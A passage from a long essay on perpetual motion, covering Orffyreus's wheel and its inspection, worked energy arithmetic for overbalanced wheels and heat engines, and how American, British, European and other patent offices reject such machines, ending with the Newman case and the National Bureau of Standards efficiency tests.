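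Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, later made the same argument with numbers. The speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the height, so a body that falls 4 feet lands only twice as fast as one that falls 1 foot. By the Cartesian measure, a body that comes down 4 feet in four separate drops of 1 foot, giving up its motion after each drop, delivers four units of motion. Sending it back up 4 feet takes only two, so each round leaves two units to spare. Leibniz had concluded that the Cartesian measure was wrong, but 's Gravesande, who accepted that measure in the 1710s, concluded that perpetual motion was possible.

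He then dropped weights into wax or soft clay and measured the dents. Their depth was proportional to the height of the fall, and therefore to the square of the speed, as Leibniz had said. In 1722 he withdrew his argument. The logic of the calculation was sound, but it took an experiment to show which of its two possible conclusions to draw.

D'Alembert gave the principle a firmer basis in his *Traité de dynamique* of 1743. He derived the conservation of living force from general laws of motion for bodies connected by rods and threads, provided that they lost no motion in hard collisions. When the Academy issued its ban, it therefore had a real argument against the usual kind of perpetual motion machine, which was built of such parts.

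### The overbalanced wheel, with numbers

In an overbalanced wheel, each weight exerts a turning effect, or torque, equal to the force of gravity on it multiplied by its horizontal distance from the axle. Take a wheel with eight 1-kilogram weights on hinged arms. Three are on the right, at distances of 60, 90 and 50 centimetres, and five are on the left, at 20, 50, 60, 50 and 20. The distances add up to 200 centimetres on each side, so each side pulls with a torque of 19.6 newton-metres and the wheel stays where it is, even though the long arm that the inventor notices is on the right. If the wheel starts in a position where the two torques differ, it swings towards a position where they are equal, rocks for a while and stops.

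A cleverer design that tries to keep the right side heavier all the way round still gains no energy over a full turn. For example, a 1-kilogram weight might go down on the right at 1 metre from the axle and come up on the left at half a metre. On the way down it drops 2 metres, and gravity does 19.6 joules of work. Raising it 1 metre on the left takes 9.8 joules. The weight also has to be lifted half a metre at the bottom, to move from the outer path to the inner one, and another half-metre at the top, to move back out. Each of these two lifts takes 4.9 joules, which brings the total needed to raise the weight to 19.6 joules, the same amount gravity supplied on the way down.

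Moving the weight in and out at other points doesn't help. Gravity does 9.8 joules of work on a 1-kilogram weight for each metre it descends, whatever its route, and raising it a metre takes the same amount. A weight that returns to its starting height has descended as far as it has risen, so the net work is zero. This holds for any number of weights on any wheel, and friction makes the wheel lose energy. John Desaguliers, who conducted experiments for the Royal Society in London, published essentially this argument in 1721.

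Desaguliers's argument assumes that the route makes no difference. Gravity near the Earth's surface behaves this way, but Jenkins points out that Newton's laws of motion alone do not require every force to do so. An inventor who claimed to have found a new kind of force could therefore accept the whole argument and still defend the machine. In 1830 the astronomer George Airy published a paper on the conditions under which perpetual motion would be possible.

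### Orffyreus's wheel

Desaguliers was responding to the most successful perpetual motion machine in history, invented by Johann Bessler, a Saxon clockmaker and healer who called himself Orffyreus. From 1712 he exhibited a series of wheels, each larger than the last, that seemed to turn by themselves and could lift weights. Leibniz had dismissed gravity-driven perpetual motion as absurd, but two years after visiting Orffyreus in 1714, he wrote to the Russian tsar's physician that the wheel was a valuable invention. Jenkins suspects that Leibniz, who was out of favour with his own employer, wanted to please foreign princes. Leibniz had also sensibly advised Orffyreus to have the wheel tested for several weeks under strict guard.

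Karl, the Landgrave (ruling prince) of Hesse-Kassel, arranged such a test in 1717 and 1718 at his castle of Weissenstein. The wheel was 12 feet across, and waxed cloth hid the inside. The Landgrave's people sealed the room for several weeks, and when they broke the seals the wheel was turning rapidly. Only the Landgrave ever saw the mechanism. Orffyreus refused to explain it to anyone else without payment. At one point he asked for £20,000, as much as the British Parliament was offering for a way to find longitude at sea.

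's Gravesande went to see the wheel in 1721 with Joseph Emanuel Fischer von Erlach, an architect who installed steam engines. *Spin Doctors* (Turner and Schaffer, 2013) describes their inspection. They tried to stop the wheel with their hands, and it almost lifted them off the ground. Once stopped, it could be restarted in either direction and soon regained its original speed. They heard weights falling inside. They examined the axle closely and found no connection with anything outside the room. 's Gravesande wrote to Isaac Newton that no external power turned the wheel. Orffyreus smashed the machine because he suspected 's Gravesande of trying to learn the secret without paying.

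In 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and said that she, her employer, his wife and his brother had taken turns driving the wheels from the next room. A mining engineer named Johann Borlach had published an engraving of such an arrangement in 1716, with the drive hidden in one of the posts that held up the axle. 's Gravesande wrote that he paid "little attention to what a servant can say about machines". Nobody can now be sure how the trick worked. Jenkins accepts the maid's account in outline, while Schaffer thinks a connection to a pump outside the room is more likely.

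The guarded test was well designed to catch someone entering the room, but Orffyreus did not need anyone to enter. The visitors could see the ends of the axle turning in their bearings, but not what was inside the posts. Witnesses who may not open a machine can rule out only the tricks they have thought of and the inventor lets them look for. A longer test would not have helped, since the people in the next room could have kept turning the wheel. Desaguliers, reasoning from mechanics in London, came closer to the truth than the professor who had handled the wheel.

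But 's Gravesande could accept the mechanics and still believe in the wheel. According to *The show that never ends* (Schaffer, 1995), he changed his mind about the law of force within eight months of writing to Newton. He then accepted that gravity alone could not drive the wheel, and decided that Orffyreus must have found some other force. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli had encouraged this idea. He thought that a "mixed" perpetual motion could combine gravity with a natural process such as fermentation, since rivers, winds and living creatures evidently kept moving. Nobody at the time could measure what went into such processes, so nobody could show that they did not give out more than they took in.

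This gap was still open when the Academy voted. The article *Perpetual Movement* in the first edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, completed in 1771, said only that the principles of mechanics gave "reason to think" such a movement was impossible. William Kenrick, a London playwright and critic, insisted in *A Lecture on the Perpetual Motion* (1771) that the mathematicians had never published a general proof. He wrote that they had only exposed the faults of particular designs and had ignored repeated public challenges to do more. Kenrick had spent nearly fifteen years on a machine of his own, and he still believed in Orffyreus. He underrated what d'Alembert and others had proved about machines made of weights and rods, but he was right that no proof covered every machine. The academicians of 1775 thus had a better argument against the overbalanced wheel than against the quadrature.

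### Adding heat to the account

The French engineer Sadi Carnot closed part of the gap in 1824 by using the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise, much as Stevin had. He wanted to know whether a better substance than steam could give an engine unlimited work from the same heat. He imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one.

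Suppose the ideal engine takes 300 joules from a hot body, turns 100 into work and passes 200 to a cold body. A rival inventor claims to get 120 joules of work from the same 300, passing on only 180. Running the ideal engine in reverse would use 100 of those 120 joules, and would take 200 joules from the cold body and return 300 to the hot one. The hot body would then have no net loss of heat, the cold body would have lost 20 joules, and 20 joules of work would be left over. Together, the engines could keep turning the cold body's heat into work indefinitely. That is a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, so the rival's claim must be false.

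Carnot described the last step differently. He thought heat was a fluid that is never created or destroyed, so he believed the pair of engines would produce work from nothing. He was wrong about heat but right that no engine can be more efficient than the ideal one. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument on the second law of thermodynamics.

By then others had measured how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In the 1840s James Joule let falling weights turn a paddle in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. He concluded that raising the temperature of a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit takes the work done by a 772-pound weight falling one foot, which is within 1 per cent of the modern figure. He got nearly the same number when he stirred mercury or rubbed iron against iron. Leibniz had guessed that the motion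 that seems to vanish in a soft collision passes to the invisible parts of the bodies, but he could not test this. Joule showed that heat appeared in a fixed proportion to the work done.

In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz brought mechanics, heat, electricity and magnetism together under one law of conservation. He too started from the assumption that perpetual motion is impossible. The law also provided an answer to Bernoulli, because fermentation uses up chemical energy and the Sun's heat drives winds and rivers, and both of these energy supplies can run down.

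### What supports the principle now

Each time people assumed that perpetual motion was impossible, the assumption led to predictions that could have failed, about slopes, pendulums, engines and paddle wheels. The predictions kept coming out right, so the principle is not circular, though it may look that way because people assumed it so often.

Physicists have also been willing to doubt the law when measurements gave them cause. In beta decay, a type of radioactivity, a nucleus emits an electron. By the late 1920s physicists knew that these electrons carried varying amounts of energy, usually less than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to accept that energy was not conserved in each decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

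The conservation of energy also has a theoretical basis. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, the system has a conserved quantity, which is its energy. If gravity were 1 per cent weaker at night, for example, a machine could gain energy by raising a weight after dark and lowering it by day. No machine can gain energy this way if the laws do not change.

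Noether's theorem applies to laws that have a certain mathematical form, as the known fundamental laws do, but it does not prove that those laws stay the same over time. The evidence for that comes from observation. For example, light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago shows that atoms behaved then as they do today. On the largest scale, the theorem's condition fails because the universe is expanding. Light travelling between galaxies stretches and loses energy, and physicists have no generally accepted way of defining a total energy for the universe that would make up for the loss. An inventor cannot exploit this, because space expands by less than one part in ten billion a year and a machine on a bench does not expand with it.

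The second law, by contrast, has a statistical basis. The molecules of a gas could all gather in one half of their box by chance. With 100 molecules, the probability of this at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and writing out the corresponding odds would take more than seven thousand billion billion digits. A perpetual motion machine of the second kind is therefore extremely improbable rather than strictly impossible, but the difference has no practical importance.

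Very small systems can briefly run against the second law of thermodynamics. In 2002 a group at the Australian National University used a laser to drag a microscopic bead through water, and found that over periods of up to about two seconds the water sometimes pushed the bead along instead of resisting it. Averaged over many runs, the second law held. A device built to exploit only those moments would have to record its measurements and then clear its memory to keep running, and clearing the memory would produce at least as much heat as the device could have turned into work.

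Someone who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine is therefore rarely disputing just one law. A motor built from ordinary magnets and coils obeys the equations of electromagnetism, and conservation of energy follows from those equations. If the motor produced surplus energy, the equations would have to be wrong by enough to turn a shaft. Power companies measure the output of large generators, which convert about 99 per cent of the mechanical energy they receive into electricity, so an unexplained gain of even a few per cent would be hard to miss. Everyone who designs transformers or calculates chemical reactions would also have to have missed the error.

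Even so, this is a different kind of certainty from Lindemann's. A theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, so no future measurement or circle-squarer's drawing can overturn it, though its proof can be flawed. Wantzel's proof had a gap that, as far as Lützen could discover, nobody pointed out for more than 150 years, although Julius Petersen had published a complete argument in 1877. The result was true all along, and mathematicians can now have a computer check every step of a proof, as they have for the transcendence of π. The laws of thermodynamics have no such proof. If independent laboratories could take a machine apart, account for everything that went in, and still find it doing work year after year, physicists would eventually have to change the law.

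## How do patent offices deal with perpetual motion?

Patent offices accept applications for perpetual motion machines, read them and reject them. In the United States, when an examiner rejects a claim, the law requires the office to notify the applicant and state its reasons, and an applicant who persists has a right to a second examination. This provision, which the USPTO reproduces in its manual, has no exception for hopeless cases. An American examiner could not just cite a rule against considering the subject, as the French Academy of Sciences did in 1852.

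Patent offices also have less to gain than the Paris Academy did from refusing to read submissions, because their applicants pay fees and perpetual motion is a tiny share of their work. Inventors filed nearly 600 perpetual motion applications in Britain between 1855 and 1903, or about twelve a year. The Academy received attempts to square the circle at only a third or a quarter of that rate, but by the 1890s the British office was receiving more than 20,000 applications a year in total. The 600 applications are counted whether or not they were refused. Britain had no technical examiners until 1884 and did not check whether inventions were new until 1905.

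### What the American rule on models requires

The Patent Act of 1836 required American inventors of every kind to supply a model whenever one could represent the invention, and the patent office limited models to about a foot in each direction. Fires destroyed thousands of models in 1836 and tens of thousands more in 1877. In 1870 Congress let the Commissioner decide whether to require models, and in 1880 the office stopped asking for them as a matter of course.

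Those models were meant to show how the parts fitted together, so a model steam engine did not have to raise steam. The present statute keeps almost the same wording, and allows the Director to require a model "of convenient size to exhibit advantageously the several parts of his invention". A separate regulation allows the office to require a *working* model if it considers one necessary for any purpose in the examination.

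American patent examiners may ask for a working model of a perpetual motion machine, but they do not have to, and they can reject an application without asking. The statute and the regulation both use the word "may". People often say that the office always demands a model, or even that it will not accept an application without one. They are usually thinking of a sentence in the manual, which says that examiners do not ordinarily require a model to show that a device works, except in cases of perpetual motion. At most, it follows that examiners ordinarily do ask for a model in those cases, and the manual does not have the force of law.

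The February 2000 edition of the USPTO's *Parts, Form, and Content of Application* states that a model "is not required as part of the application as filed", although an examiner may require one later. That edition has the same exception for perpetual motion in nearly the same words, so the practice has hardly changed in a quarter of a century.

The manual is less clear about whether an inventor may send something else instead. Its next sentence lets applicants choose how to satisfy the examiner that a device works. On its own, that sentence covers every applicant, but the exception just before it may mean that it doesn't apply to perpetual motion machines.

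The rules for handling models don't suit perpetual motion machines very well. The inventor has to send photographs of the model from several angles, and anyone who submits a video has to supply still pictures from it. A still picture looks much the same whether or not the machine is running. Examiners are also supposed to turn away any model they can't conveniently store in an artifact folder, which would have excluded Orffyreus's 12-foot wheel. The practical alternative is for the inventor to demonstrate the machine at an interview and take it home, as long as a full description of the demonstration goes into the file.

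### How an American examiner rejects a machine

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on an electrical converter with a new arrangement of magnets. According to the application, it draws 100 watts and delivers 120.

The examiner starts with the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the inventor wants to stop others from making. If they include the extra 20 watts, the examiner has two grounds for rejection. The first is Section 101 of the patent statute, which requires utility. The patent office's manual, which the patent consultancy BlueIron reproduces with annotations in *MPEP § 2104*, gives perpetual motion as an example of an inoperative invention. The second is Section 112, which requires enablement. The treatise chapter *Chapter §10.06 Inoperability* points out that an inoperable invention cannot logically meet this requirement.

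American courts set a low bar for usefulness. Under a 1992 appeal ruling that BlueIron includes in its copy, a device fails only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result". It may work crudely, or do only some of what the inventor intended. A converter that drew 100 watts and delivered 90 would pass easily. The problem is claiming that it delivers 120. An inventor can therefore rescue the application by dropping the claim to surplus energy and claiming the arrangement of magnets instead, if it is new and not obvious. The National Law Review points out that an apparently incredible invention may contain a useful part.

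If the inventor keeps the claim to 120 watts, the examiner has to make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to succeed unless the applicant answers it, and can't just write "perpetual motion" on the form. Under USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, the examiner should explain in detail why the invention lacks a credible use and should supply supporting documents where possible. An ordinary physics textbook will do, and the documents can be of any date, whereas those used to show that an invention is not new normally have to be older than the application. If no document is available, the examiner should say so and explain the scientific basis for the conclusion, according to guidelines the office published in the Federal Register (1995). An examiner who cannot make the case should not reject the application for lacking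 a credible use. D'Alembert's curt rejections of quadratures would not have met this standard.

The USPTO is cautious about calling an invention's use "incredible" because the word is easy to misuse. Its legal analysis for staff lists perpetual motion alongside other inventions with uses that the office or the courts had refused to believe, including a way of changing the taste of food with a magnetic field, a flying machine with flapping wings, a method of controlling ageing and a method of restoring hair growth. The analysis describes such cases as rare and warns examiners not to use the label unless a rejection is clearly proper. Restoring hair growth, unlike perpetual motion, does not violate energy conservation or any other law of nature.

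Perpetual motion does get one shortcut. Examiners normally raise all the problems with an application at once so that the applicant can answer them together. USPTO's *707.07(g) Piecemeal Examination* allows them to limit their action to a single issue when the application describes perpetual motion, a practice the office traces to a 1903 Commissioner's decision, *Ex parte Payne*. They should still cite the best earlier inventions they can readily find and explain why these are relevant, but they need not compare them with each claim. This could save a good deal of work when an application has many claims, though the examiner still has to read enough to be sure what the machine is supposed to do.

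### What the inventor would have to show

Once the examiner has made a prima facie case, the burden passes to the applicant, who can amend the claims, argue that the examiner is wrong or supply evidence. But the applicant cannot add new matter to the description after filing. If the inventor of the converter discovers next year that it needs a different winding, adding it will require a new application.

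The examiner then weighs all the evidence and asks whether a person of ordinary skill in the field would find the promised use credible. A pair of meter readings from the converter would not be very persuasive, because an irregular current is easy to mismeasure. A better test would be to disconnect the supply, feed 100 of the 120 watts back into the converter and use the other 20 to light a lamp. An hour of this would prove little, since the lamp would use only 20 watt-hours, not much more than a phone battery holds. In a week the lamp would use about 3.4 kilowatt-hours, and a lithium-ion battery holding that much would weigh at least about 13 kilograms. If the converter weighed less than that, and the examiner could take it apart and move it to another room, a hidden battery would no longer explain the result. The examiner would still have to rule out fuel and power sent through the air.

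The evidence also has to concern the machine in the application. Under the American guidelines, the applicant must show how the evidence relates to the properties that the application originally described. In 1988 an appeal board of the European Patent Office gave no weight to affidavits about Joseph Newman's energy machine, partly because they lacked details of how the devices were built.

The board added that such evidence could not have made up for an inadequate description. Nor would a working model do so in the United States. A successful demonstration would answer the objection that the converter is inoperative, but people who read the patent would still have to be able to build the converter from the description. The inventor does not have to understand why the machine works, and may even have the wrong theory. Orffyreus could have met a request for a model, but he could not have patented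 his machine while keeping its mechanism secret.

### Britain: when the physics is not in doubt

The British office reaches the same result by requiring industrial application, meaning that the invention can be made or used in some kind of industry. The office's manual chapter *Industrial application*, last updated in January 2024, cites three cases for the view that perpetual motion machines fail this test. Two are decisions on applications by Paez (1983) and Webb (1988), and the third is a case that Peter Crowley brought against the office in 2014.

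Examiners can also object that the description is insufficient, roughly the British counterpart of a failure of enablement. This helps when an inventor leaves the impossible part out of the claims. The manual's example is a "flying gyroscope" that the inventor claims only as an object with a certain construction. Anyone could make the object and perhaps find some use for it, but if the inventor states in the description that it will fly, the examiner can object that following the instructions will not produce flight.

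A perpetual motion machine is an extreme example of an invention that cannot work as its inventor describes, and the objection to such inventions does not depend on a law as fundamental as the conservation of energy. In 2002, for example, a hearing officer (a senior official who decides disputes within the office) considered a patent on a photo booth camera. The inventors had folded the path of the light and claimed that this narrowed the depth of field, the range of distances over which a picture looks sharp. The hearing officer held that folding the path could not do this, so the invention lacked both industrial application and a sufficient description.

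British examiners weigh the evidence on the balance of probabilities. In a case about Blacklight Power, a company with a disputed theory, the Patents Court allowed for the possibility that an examiner may be unable to settle a question of physics. If there is substantial doubt about a fact that could decide the matter, the examiner should ask whether the applicant's theory has a reasonable prospect of being found valid at a full trial with expert witnesses. If it does, the application should go ahead.

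The prospect has to rest on credible material, and an applicant who has had ample opportunity to produce some gets less benefit of the doubt. Hearing officers who later applied the test considered whether the theory was consistent with generally accepted theories, whether it made predictions that evidence had confirmed, and how far scientists in the field accepted it.

None of this helps a perpetual motion inventor. The judge in the Blacklight case said that there was no substantial doubt about such a machine and no reasonable prospect that a trial would change the result. This is about as close as a patent office comes to a standing refusal, although an official still reads the application. Once the official has correctly identified the claim as perpetual motion, the details of the design can't change the outcome. The official therefore mainly has to avoid mistaking something like James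 Cox's barometer clock for perpetual motion.

### The European Patent Office and the gravity engine

The EPO's grounds are similar to Britain's, and the objection depends on what the inventor has claimed. The EPO's *GL G III 1 General remarks* lets an examiner object to a lack of industrial application only if the claim specifies the machine's function or purpose. If the inventor claims only a particular construction, the objection is insufficient disclosure. This objection applies even if a competent workshop could build the machine from the drawings, because the EPO's *GL F III 3 Insufficient disclosure* treats carrying out the invention as including its "successful performance", which is inherently impossible for a perpetual motion machine. If the inventor claims the machine's function, both objections apply.

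The EPO's *T 1336/13* (2015) shows how much attention such a machine can receive. In December 2008, Georgios Lourgas filed an international application for a "gravity engine", a more complicated version of the overbalanced wheel. Weighted arms slid back and forth through an off-centre shaft as they rotated, and wheels on their ends rolled around the inside of a roughly oval shell. Each arm therefore extended further on one side of the shaft than on the other, which was supposed to keep the engine turning.

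The authority that searched for earlier inventions objected at once that Lourgas proposed to get energy out without putting any in. The examining division refused the application in March 2013 because it found no source for the energy needed to raise the arms' centre of gravity from its lowest position, however many arms there were and whatever path they took. Lourgas appealed. He accepted that energy is conserved but thought that gravity supplied the energy, much as it makes a stone fall.

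The appeal board answered that gravity is a force and not a form of energy. A falling arm turns potential energy into energy of motion, but raising it again takes just as much energy. The board said Lourgas had not explained how an elliptical path or a second arm would add energy. He also argued that the engine turned the downward direction of gravity into rotation, which the board thought implied that objects could sometimes fall upwards. Lourgas sent a last letter about the engine's environmental benefits, and two weeks later, in February 2015, the board dismissed his appeal. He had applied more than six years earlier.

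The board took Lourgas's reasoning seriously and showed him where it went wrong, as Pingré and Jeaurat had done for circle-squarers. His replies suggest that he was no easier to persuade than many of them had been. But a patent office must give an applicant reasons whether or not they change his mind, so it could not have skipped them by complaining, as the Academy did, that explanations were useless.

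### India, Japan and China

In India the exclusion is in the statute. Under section 3(a) of the Patents Act of 1970, something that is frivolous, or that claims anything "obviously contrary to well established natural laws", is not an invention. This sounds more like the Academy's rule than the American and European ones do, but an examiner still has to apply it to a particular application and report the objection, and the applicant can reply and ask for a hearing. The word "obviously" leaves room for claims that conflict with a law of nature only on one interpretation of the evidence. The Indian office can also require a model, but this power covers every kind of invention.

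Japan's Patent Act defines an invention as a creation of technical ideas that uses the laws of nature. Under the Japanese office's guidelines, a device that breaks those laws, such as a perpetual motion machine, cannot be using them and so does not meet the definition. China requires practical applicability, which means that someone can make or use the invention and that it can produce effective results. Chinese examiners check this before considering whether an invention is new or inventive, so they can reject a perpetual motion machine without first comparing it with every earlier one. The American shortcut of limiting an action to one issue has much the same purpose.

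All these offices rely on the same physics, and the choice of legal ground seldom affects the result, but it does affect how an applicant might try to avoid refusal. If the objection depends on the function stated in the claim, the applicant can delete the function and claim only the hardware. The examiner then has to read the description to find out what the hardware is for.

### A Canadian steam plant

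In 1979 the Canadian patent office ruled on a more ambitious machine, in a decision that the Canadian Intellectual Property Office has published. Konrad Otta had applied for a patent on a "Self Energizing Power Amplifier" in December 1976. In one version, batteries would supply 3 to 4 kilowatts to heat a boiler, and the steam would drive a turbine of 500 horsepower, or 373 kilowatts. Part of the turbine's output would run an alternator that took over the heating, so the batteries could be switched off. The remaining 369 or 370 kilowatts would drive a generator to supply power for other uses.

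The examiner only had to compare the figures. A boiler that received 4 kilowatts of heat could not deliver nearly a hundred times as much power to a turbine, because the other 370 kilowatts would have had to come from nothing. Even a large power station at the time turned only about 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, so 4 kilowatts of heat would have yielded at most 1.6 kilowatts of electricity. With the batteries off, the plant would have used up the heat in its boiler and stopped.

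Otta responded to the examiner's rejection with six letters in which he discussed steam-driven vehicles but gave no documented evidence that the plant could amplify power. The office had asked him for a model in two related applications and never received one. The Patent Appeal Board agreed with the examiner that the invention was inoperable and therefore useless in the legal sense. It also found the description inadequate, because a skilled person who followed it could not have produced the promised effect. The Commissioner of Patents refused the patent on 16 May 1979.

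The examiner cited an encyclopedia of science for the physics, and the board quoted a column on perpetual motion from the *Ottawa Journal*. The column was adequate because any physics teacher could have confirmed the only scientific point at issue, though it would have been a poor authority on a difficult technical question. The board took more trouble over the law, quoting half a dozen court decisions on what makes an invention useful.

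### Who bears the cost

A patent office can ask for a model in one sentence of a letter, and if none arrives, as in Otta's case, the examiner has one more reason to doubt the claim. But the examiner still has to read the application, write out the reasons for the decision and respond if the inventor argues. The Academy's 1775 rule saved its commissioners nearly all of that work.

A working model may be a heavy expense for an honest inventor with only a design on paper. The expense falls on people whose machines could not have worked, though they don't know that when they start to build. Some probably learn more from watching their machine stop than they would from an examiner's letter. An inventor whose machine worked would have little to complain about, because the model would already exist and would be worth far more than the cost of transporting it. Under the Academy's rule, even that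 inventor could not have got a hearing.

The Academy's rule had the advantage of giving the public a general warning, in print, that these projects were hopeless and had ruined people. A patent office gives its reasons in the file of a single application, where few investors will look. Offices also publish most applications about eighteen months after the inventor first files, usually before deciding whether to grant a patent. Lourgas's gravity engine had an official publication number from 2010, three years before the refusal. Someone raising money for such a machine could show such a number to people who don't know the difference between an application and a patent. But anyone who finds the file can read exactly why the office rejected the machine, which is more than the Academy offered after 1775.

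Asking for a model takes a patent office little work, mainly because inventors so rarely send one. If an inventor brings a machine that runs and witnesses who vouch for it, as Newman did, the office has to decide who will test it, how, and what result would be enough.

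## What happened when a patent office was made to test a machine?

On 18 August 1980 (1979 in some accounts), Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for an American patent on an electrical machine. A year later he changed the application's title to "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". The case lasted almost nine years, during which the patent office went from refusing to look at the machine to insisting on a test.

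According to *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Newman built several versions of his machine, each of which looked much like an ordinary electric motor or generator apart from its enormous coil. A magnet of 90 to 500 pounds turned inside or beside a copper coil weighing 500 to 9,200 pounds. One coil reportedly contained 55 miles of wire. Batteries supplied current to the coil through a commutator, a switch that rotates with the magnet and repeatedly reverses the connection.

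Newman believed that electricity and magnetism consist of tiny spinning particles that behave like gyroscopes. He said his machine used them to release some of the energy stored in matter, in accordance with Einstein's E = mc². He therefore denied that it was a perpetual motion machine, reasonably, since if the copper supplied the extra energy, none of it came from nothing. No one could have refuted him by weighing the coil, because an extra 4 watts for a year would use up little more than a millionth of a gram.

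### The office declines to look

An examiner rejected the application in August 1981. Newman sent affidavits that the machine worked and invited the examiner to come and see it. The examiner declined, and rejected the application again the following January, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *In re Newman* (1985). Newman then appealed to the office's Board of Appeals and ran a model for its members. They upheld the rejection in November 1982 without mentioning the demonstration.

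The Board accepted that a skilled worker could build the motor from Newman's description. But it reasoned that no motor could run at more than 100 per cent efficiency, because the owner could then feed some of the output back into the input and run it for ever. "Such a machine is impossible," the Board wrote. Newman therefore had to show either that his machine did not conflict with known principles or that the principles were wrong. He had tried to show the first by citing Einstein, but he had no evidence that his coil turned any mass into energy. This objection was better than the label "perpetual motion" because it applied to the machine as Newman himself explained it.

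### The special master's report

Newman sued the Commissioner of Patents in January 1983 and gained impressive support while the case was pending. The magazine Farm Show reported that more than 100 people had signed affidavits for him and that Roger Hastings, a physicist at Sperry Univac, had measured more than ten times as much energy coming out of the machine as going in. A New Orleans television presenter took two reluctant engineers from the station to Newman's garage. Science's *Newman's Impossible Motor* (1984) reports that they changed their minds after seeing oscilloscope readings and watching the machine apparently recharge batteries. According to *In Re Newman* (Kramer, 1988), Lawrence Wharton, a NASA physicist who had volunteered to help the patent office with the case, also became convinced that the machine's efficiency was well above 100 per cent.

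The judge had so much contradictory material that he appointed a special master, an outside expert who studies a case and recommends findings. This was William Schuyler, a former Commissioner of Patents. In September 1984 Schuyler reported that nothing corroborated Newman's theory, but that there was "overwhelming" evidence that his prototype put out more energy than it took in. He found "no contradictory factual evidence" and concluded that Newman was entitled to a patent if he met the other legal requirements.

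Schuyler's conclusion was wrong but understandable. Newman had test reports from universities and elsewhere. The office had turned down his invitations, so it had no measurements of its own. Its evidence included an affidavit in which J. Rabinow of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, gave the opinion that the result was impossible. Schuyler took the conflict with thermodynamics as a reason to doubt Newman's explanation, but it was also a reason to doubt the measurements.

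According to IPWatchdog's *The Patent Law of Perpetual Motion* (2011), the judge refused to adopt the finding because it apparently contradicted the first law of thermodynamics. He sent the application back to a different examiner rather than simply ruling for the office. In November 1984 that examiner rejected it and ordered Newman to submit working models of three versions to the Bureau. The examiner said that people with an interest in the machine had done the earlier tests, and that disinterested people should now do some.

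This time Newman refused, saying that he had already demonstrated a model to the Board and that building more was a needless burden. The office declared his application abandoned, but his lawsuit was still pending, and in October 1985 the judge ordered him to hand over a machine.

### The terms of the test

The Commissioner had asked for one-sided terms. The Bureau would keep the machine for at least seven months and design the tests after receiving it. Newman and his lawyer could watch but could not bring an expert. The judge cut the time to thirty days and allowed one more observer at the final tests, but he also let the Bureau disable the machine without warning Newman first.

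Newman appealed against these terms, and in *In re Newman* (1986) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit gave him part of what he wanted. The court upheld the order for a test, because the office may ask for more proof when it has reasonable grounds to doubt a device. But it barred the Bureau from taking the machine apart without his consent. As Kramer explains, the office had said that the Bureau would dismantle the machine only after finding that it worked. The judges concluded that the purpose would be to learn why it worked, which was not the office's concern. They also stressed that testers must be objective. A Bureau spokesman had criticised the machine to the press before the Bureau had tested it, and another employee had criticised it in an affidavit without seeing it.

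The ban on dismantling the machine did no harm because the machine failed. If it had passed, the ban would have been a serious problem, because an energy surplus from a sealed coil would have raised suspicion of a hidden power source. Orffyreus's wheel raised the same suspicion because visitors could not look inside the posts that held it up.

### Three months at the Bureau

The patent office asked the Bureau to do the tests, and the Bureau agreed only after the Commissioner appealed personally. The machine arrived on 24 January 1986, damaged in transit and without batteries. Robert Hebner, the physicist in charge, wrote to ask how to operate it and where to measure its output. Newman's lawyer sent four pages from Newman's own book. In them Hastings described connecting a fluorescent tube across the coil and seeing it light to "perhaps 10%" of full brightness, so Hebner decided to measure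 the output there.

Newman came to the laboratory on 10 February with 116 nine-volt batteries. He repaired and adjusted the machine, grounded it to a wall outlet, and turned the magnet by hand to start it. Hebner asked him where he wanted the output measured. Newman's lawyer advised him not to answer, and they left.

The Bureau published its test plan on 20 March and ran the tests on weekdays until June. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986) describe the method in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*. They found the input power by measuring the voltage of the battery pack and the current leaving it. Two wattmeters of different design multiplied voltage by current from moment to moment and averaged the results. They found the output power by connecting a resistor across the coil and measuring how much power it turned into heat. They used resistors of 50,000 to 400,000 ohms and battery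 packs of about 800 and 1,000 volts.

The engineers measured the output in three ways to avoid relying on any one instrument. An active attenuator scaled the voltage down for an ordinary digital voltmeter. A thermal element contained a small heater that warmed up with the current. The simplest method used a pair of 200,000-ohm resistors, one for each end of the coil, but it read too high because the commutator briefly cut the coil's connection to ground once in every turn. The thermal element also read too high because it picked up stray signals, and it showed some power even when the engineers had short-circuited its input.

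| Output measurement | Efficiency before correction | Known overstatement | Corrected efficiency | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active attenuator | 27–60% | none | 27–60% | ±4 points |
| Thermal element | 34–64% | 5 points | 29–59% | ±4 points |
| Pair of resistors | 38–77% | 10 points | 28–67% | ±6 points |

These figures explain why published accounts disagree. The judge gave the range as 27 to 77 per cent, which comes from the uncorrected readings. *Is It Perpetual Motion?*, in the magazine Invention & Technology, gave the corrected range of 27 to 67 per cent. IPWatchdog gives 87 per cent, which matches neither. Adding the full 6 points of uncertainty raises the best corrected result to 73 per cent, still far below the 100 per cent that Newman had to exceed.

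The machine's efficiency fell as sparks burned away the insulating tape on the commutator, so the engineers kept replacing the tape, but the load affected efficiency more. In one run with the 400,000-ohm resistor, the machine took in about 3.6 watts and delivered 1.1. In another with the 50,000-ohm resistor, it took in about 6.3 watts and delivered 3.8. The efficiency doubled, but the machine lost 2.5 watts both times. Across all the measurements, the loss was never less than 2.2 watts.

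### How pulses can mislead an honest witness

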